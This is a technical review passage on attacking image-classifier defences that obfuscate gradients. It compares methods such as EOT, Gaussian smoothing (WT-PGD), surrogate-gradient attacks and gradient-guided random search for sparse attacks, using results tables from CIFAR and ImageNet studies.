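Averaging gradients over masks can't help against defences that use rounding or similar steps, because every sampled gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues run such a defence normally on the forward pass but replace it with a smooth function on the backward pass. Rounding barely changes an image, for example, so they can treat its derivative as 1. Using the smooth function on both passes worked much worse or not at all.

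A jagged loss has a gradient at almost every point, but each gradient is valid only over a tiny distance. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) created such a loss on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defence by k-Winners-Take-All*. Their k-WTA defence keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, and the loss then jumps. Averaging over nearby images can recover the overall slope, and dropout masks might do the same if they change the image enough.

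The model may also be truly robust, in which case there is no adversarial perturbation for averaging to find. An attacker running only PGD cannot distinguish this case from the other three.

### A jagged slope and a flat region

Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel, by an amount t, and the loss is t + 0.05·sin(20πt), a steady rise with a ripple on top. The slope swings between −2.1 and 4.1, and the gradient has the wrong sign at about 40% of points. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to t and averages the loss, the slope of the averaged loss stays between 0.98 and 1.02. The mean of just 16 sampled gradients has the right sign about 96% of the time.

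Now suppose the loss is zero until t reaches 0.5 and rises with slope 1 after that. Starting from t = 0, the same noise would reach the rise only with a draw ten standard deviations from its mean, so in practice every sampled gradient is zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 would reach it 2.3% of the time, but on pixel values from 0 to 1, noise that strong would hide much of the image. Masks also fail if the current change is 0.3, because a mask leaves either 0 or 0.3 and the loss is flat at both. Unlike Gaussian noise, which samples points on all sides of the current image, masks on the perturbation sample only between the original image and the current one.

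Averaging gradients can also give a different result from averaging losses. Suppose the loss rises in jumps of 0.01, one for every 0.01 increase in t. The gradient is zero between jumps, so any average of sampled gradients is zero, although the average loss under noise rises with a slope of about 1. The identity behind EOT does not apply here because it assumes a loss without jumps. The attacker can still find the slope by measuring the loss at t = 0 and t = 0.1, between which the loss rises by 0.1.

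With many pixels, the standard estimator averages

u · [ L(z + μu) − L(z) ] / μ

over random Gaussian directions u, where z is the current image and μ sets the size of the test step. The mean of this estimate is the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed loss. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this result to analyse a defence against such estimates, which adds a second function with similar values but different gradients.

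### Smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, turned this kind of smoothing into a general attack. They use the Weierstrass transform, which is a convolution with a Gaussian. It replaces the loss at each point with a weighted average of the losses around it:

L̃(z) = ∫ k(z − u) · L(u) du = E[ L(z + ξ) ]

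Here k is the Gaussian density, and ξ is noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. The integral has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, so the attack, called WT-PGD, estimates it by sampling. At each step, it makes m noisy copies of the current image, computes a gradient at each, and moves along the sign of their mean. Against a stochastic defence, it also draws n random versions of the model for each copy:

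g = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(z + ξᵢ)

Eustratiadis and colleagues set m and n to 16 and σ to 0.05. The copies are too similar to smooth the loss if the noise is much weaker, and they no longer resemble the image if it is much stronger.

They also prove a bound on the sampling error of the smoothed loss. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then with probability at least 1 − p the error is at most

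Kσ·√( 4d·ln(1/p)/m ) + 2K·ln(1/p)/(3m)

where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 with m = 16 and p = 5%, this comes to about 2.5K, while the proof assumes that the loss varies by no more than K in total. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at the settings they used. It also excludes losses with jumps, such as that of k-WTA, and it covers the loss rather than the gradient that the attack follows.

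The experiments included four stochastic defences, which all add Gaussian noise inside the network. PNI adds it to the convolutional layers, L2P learns a separate noise strength for each parameter, SE-SNN adds noise only to the second-to-last layer, and WCA adds correlated noise. The two deterministic defences were k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries (AA), which shifts each image towards the label the network already predicts. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

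| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | WT-PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | WT-PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| L2P | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| AA | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing strengthened the attack in every comparison. With a larger network on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by a further 8.4 to 24.5 percentage points. Adding it to ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from changes in the model's output, lowered accuracy by a further 5.7 to 18.2 points.

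WT-PGD uses 256 gradients per step against a stochastic defence. Against PNI, L2P and SE-SNN, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy more than 10 steps of WT-PGD, and would have used fewer gradients even if each PGD step had averaged 16 draws of the model (1,600 against 2,560). The case for smoothing is clearest with k-WTA, where 10 smoothed steps used 160 gradients and left 33.1% accuracy, while 100 ordinary steps left 48.2%.

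An attack on AA may not need smoothing. In the workshop version of the paper, Eustratiadis and colleagues explain that AA's extra layer reinforces wrong labels as well as right ones, so any perturbation that fools the underlying network also fools the defended model. A white-box attacker can therefore ignore the layer and attack the network directly.

### Smoothing combined with EOT

EOT averages over the model's randomness at one image, while the Weierstrass transform averages over nearby images. Eustratiadis and colleagues tested each alone and both together, with 10 steps on CIFAR-10:

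| Method | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| EOT, 16 draws | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Smoothing, 16 copies | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

They conclude that the two methods complement each other, partly because neither alone matched the combination even with 32 samples. However, the combination used 256 gradients per step, eight times as many as the largest test of either method alone. A fair test would compare it with 256 EOT draws. The 16 by 16 grid of noisy copies and model versions is also an inefficient way to use 256 gradients. Drawing a new noisy copy and a new version of the model for every gradient estimates the same average at least as accurately, because no two samples share the same noise.

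All these results are evidence only for Gaussian noise. Eustratiadis and colleagues did not apply dropout masks to the perturbation, the image or the network, and none of their stochastic defences uses dropout. Masks might smooth the loss less in the same setting, because with a keep probability of one half and pixel values from 0 to 1, mask noise on a dense perturbation of 8/255 is only about a third as strong as σ.

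### How much accuracy remained real

An earlier attack on k-WTA suggests that 16 samples were far too few. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, first ran PGD for 400 steps and found that it succeeded mostly by chance. They then used 20,000 Gaussian perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from the originally reported 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

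That attack used 2 million perturbed images for each input, compared with 1,600 in the 100-step WT-PGD test. The networks were trained separately, but accuracy probably stayed at 30.7% under WT-PGD more because the attack was weak than because k-WTA was strong. Tramèr and colleagues' printed formula averages gradients, but the text around it describes a black-box attack that estimates them from differences in the loss, so it is unclear which method they used. Only estimates from loss differences would capture the jumps between the flat pieces of the k-WTA loss.

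### Using another model's gradients

An attacker can also avoid a misleading gradient by computing the gradient on a related model instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) did this with a defence that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the predictions and takes the third-highest score for each label. The defence's loss surface had large spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, and averaging over it also helped but left small spikes.

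They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and then tested the perturbations on the full defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images as they added each technique. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of attacks for dense perturbations.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
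| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding a new loss, more steps and more samples | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax brought the largest single drop. EOT added only 5.1 and 2.7 points at first, though the last row also includes up to 100 EOT samples per step. Averaging helped, but less than attacking a better model.

Some defences mislead attackers even though their loss is not jagged. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined large random noise and single-step adversarial training with label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct label less than full probability. As they increased the label smoothing, accuracy under PGD rose from zero to about 75%. The loss became smooth near the training images, but adversarial examples remained further away. This resembles the flat region in the one-dimensional example, so adding noise would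 probably help an attacker little.

Their attack, G-PGA, uses a surrogate whose gradients do not mislead. At each step, it pushes the target's output towards the surrogate's output and away from the target's own output on the original image. It also increases a cross-entropy loss weighted partly by the surrogate's scores. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for models that all used label smoothing. The Carlini-Wagner column gives results for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

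| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | G-PGA, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing with single-step training | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Feature scattering | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 53.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% |

G-PGA greatly reduced the accuracy of the first two models but barely changed that of the last two. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of feature scattering fell from 42.0% under PGD to 1.1% under G-PGA.

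### GRS and the true loss

GRS, short for gradient-guided random search, takes a different approach to unreliable gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced it for sparse attacks. The gradient only suggests which pixels to change, and the attack checks every suggestion by running the network:

1. Use the gradient to predict how much each unused pixel would help and how much each perturbed pixel contributes.
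2. Draw pixels to add and remove at random, favouring those the gradient recommends.
3. Set each added pixel to the extreme value that the sign of its gradient favours.
4. Keep the swap only if it lowers the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label.

GRS cannot propose the same pixel again until it accepts a swap or runs out of pixels to try. Without this rule, it would keep returning to a few pixels with misleadingly large gradients.

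The study compared the gradient's predictions with the actual effect of adding or removing single pixels. A rank correlation of 1 means that the gradient puts the pixels in the right order, and a negative value means that it tends to reverse the order. These are the values during the attack, shortly before step 1,000:

| Models | Pixels to add | Pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 models | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
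| Standard CIFAR-10 model | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Two CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Standard ImageNet ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| Four robust ImageNet models | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

Gradients are much better at ranking which pixels to remove than which to add, at least on ImageNet. For a robust ResNet-18, the top 0.1% of candidates to add should have lowered the lead by 0.074 on average, based on the gradients, but they raised it by 0.020. Such errors are possible because sparse attacks change each pixel so much.

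On sAT and sTRADES, the two models trained against sparse attacks using Sparse-PGD, the gradient gives misleading rankings. With 20 pixels, the better of the two Sparse-PGD variants left 75.0% of images correctly classified on sAT and 80.5% on sTRADES. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, left only 35.2% and 61.4%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Sparse-RS* that their random search could beat white-box sparse attacks. GRS left 34.8% and 58.0%. Its advantage over Sparse-RS on sTRADES is hard to explain, because no measurement of single swaps favours the gradient there.

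Checking the loss before accepting a swap made the biggest difference. A version of GRS that accepted every swap left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images correctly classified across ten tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an attack may change 20 of 1,024 pixels, and at least 10 of those it changes must be among the 50 that help. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every swap succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

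GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, in eight of 18 main comparisons, statistically level in nine and weaker in one. It takes less than half the computation of a full run of the ensemble. On the robust ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, GRS reduced accuracy to 7.7% and the ensemble reduced it to 7.6%. The ensemble was stronger on the standard ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, where it reduced accuracy to 0.3%, compared with 0.9% for GRS.

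### Does PGDTrim have the same protection?

PGDTrim also measures the true loss when it scores pixels, so a misleading gradient cannot directly reverse its ranking. This is a good reason to use masked averages on models like sAT and sTRADES. The case is weaker on the robust ResNet-50, where one backward pass ranked pixels for removal with a correlation of 0.65. But that correlation is for removing single pixels from 50, and PGDTrim often removes half of several thousand at once.

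The protection doesn't extend to the perturbation itself, because Dropout-PGD still follows gradients. If every gradient is zero, the perturbation stays at its random starting values. The masked averages may then correctly identify its best pixels, but the values of those pixels are still random.

Dropout-PGD checks the unmasked loss after each step and returns the best candidate, but each new step starts from the latest perturbation, even if it is worse than an earlier one. The GRS experiments suggest that this starting point matters. The version that accepted every swap did much worse, even though it stopped as soon as it fooled the network and so could not lose a success. Random swaps disturb an attack more than small PGD steps do, so the effect on PGDTrim could be smaller. Returning to the best perturbation after a bad step would be easy to test.

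### Recent tests for misleading gradients

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients. Single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The other two signs are that larger perturbations don't make the attack more successful and that an attack with no limit on perturbation size ever fails. Popovic and colleagues warn that a stochastic defence can show none of these signs and still owe its robustness to obfuscation. Naseer and colleagues found that defences with label smoothing generally showed none of them either.

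In a more direct test, *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of an image-compression defence with random noise. The attack was about as strong as before, so the original gradient had provided little guidance.

Plots of the loss are harder to interpret. *DRIFT* (2025) averaged the loss of a stochastic defence over 128 random draws and plotted it in two random directions, up to 3/255 from the image. The surface was smooth and nearly flat, which *DRIFT* takes as a sign that the defence doesn't rely on obfuscation. But the loss varied by only about 0.00005, and a flat region around the image would look much the same. Random directions also rarely lead to adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues used the direction of a known adversarial example as one axis of their plot, which makes a hidden weakness easier to see.

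None of these tests applied random masks to the perturbation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, found no single procedure that detects misleading gradients in both deterministic and stochastic defences.

### Why the robust ResNet-50 is not a test of obfuscation

Adversarial training does not usually make gradients misleading, so PGDTrim's 100% success on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 does not show that masks can overcome misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training obfuscates gradients. Naseer and colleagues' results on adversarially trained ResNet-50s for ImageNet also support this. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 32.1%, and AutoAttack and G-PGA both reduced it to 30.0%. PGD therefore found most of the errors that the stronger attacks found.

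The network that Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked was trained to resist small changes to every pixel, not extreme changes to a few. A successful sparse attack exposes that gap, with or without dropout masks. With 100 pixels, GRS left 3.0% of images correctly classified and sparse-AutoAttack left 3.7%.

sAT and sTRADES would make a better test, since Sparse-PGD fails on many images where random search succeeds. Running PGDTrim on them with and without dropout, at equal cost, would show whether the masks help when gradients mislead. A third version could keep the masked scoring but replace Dropout-PGD with random changes that it accepts only when the true loss improves. If that version did best, the benefit would come from measuring losses rather than from smoothing gradients.
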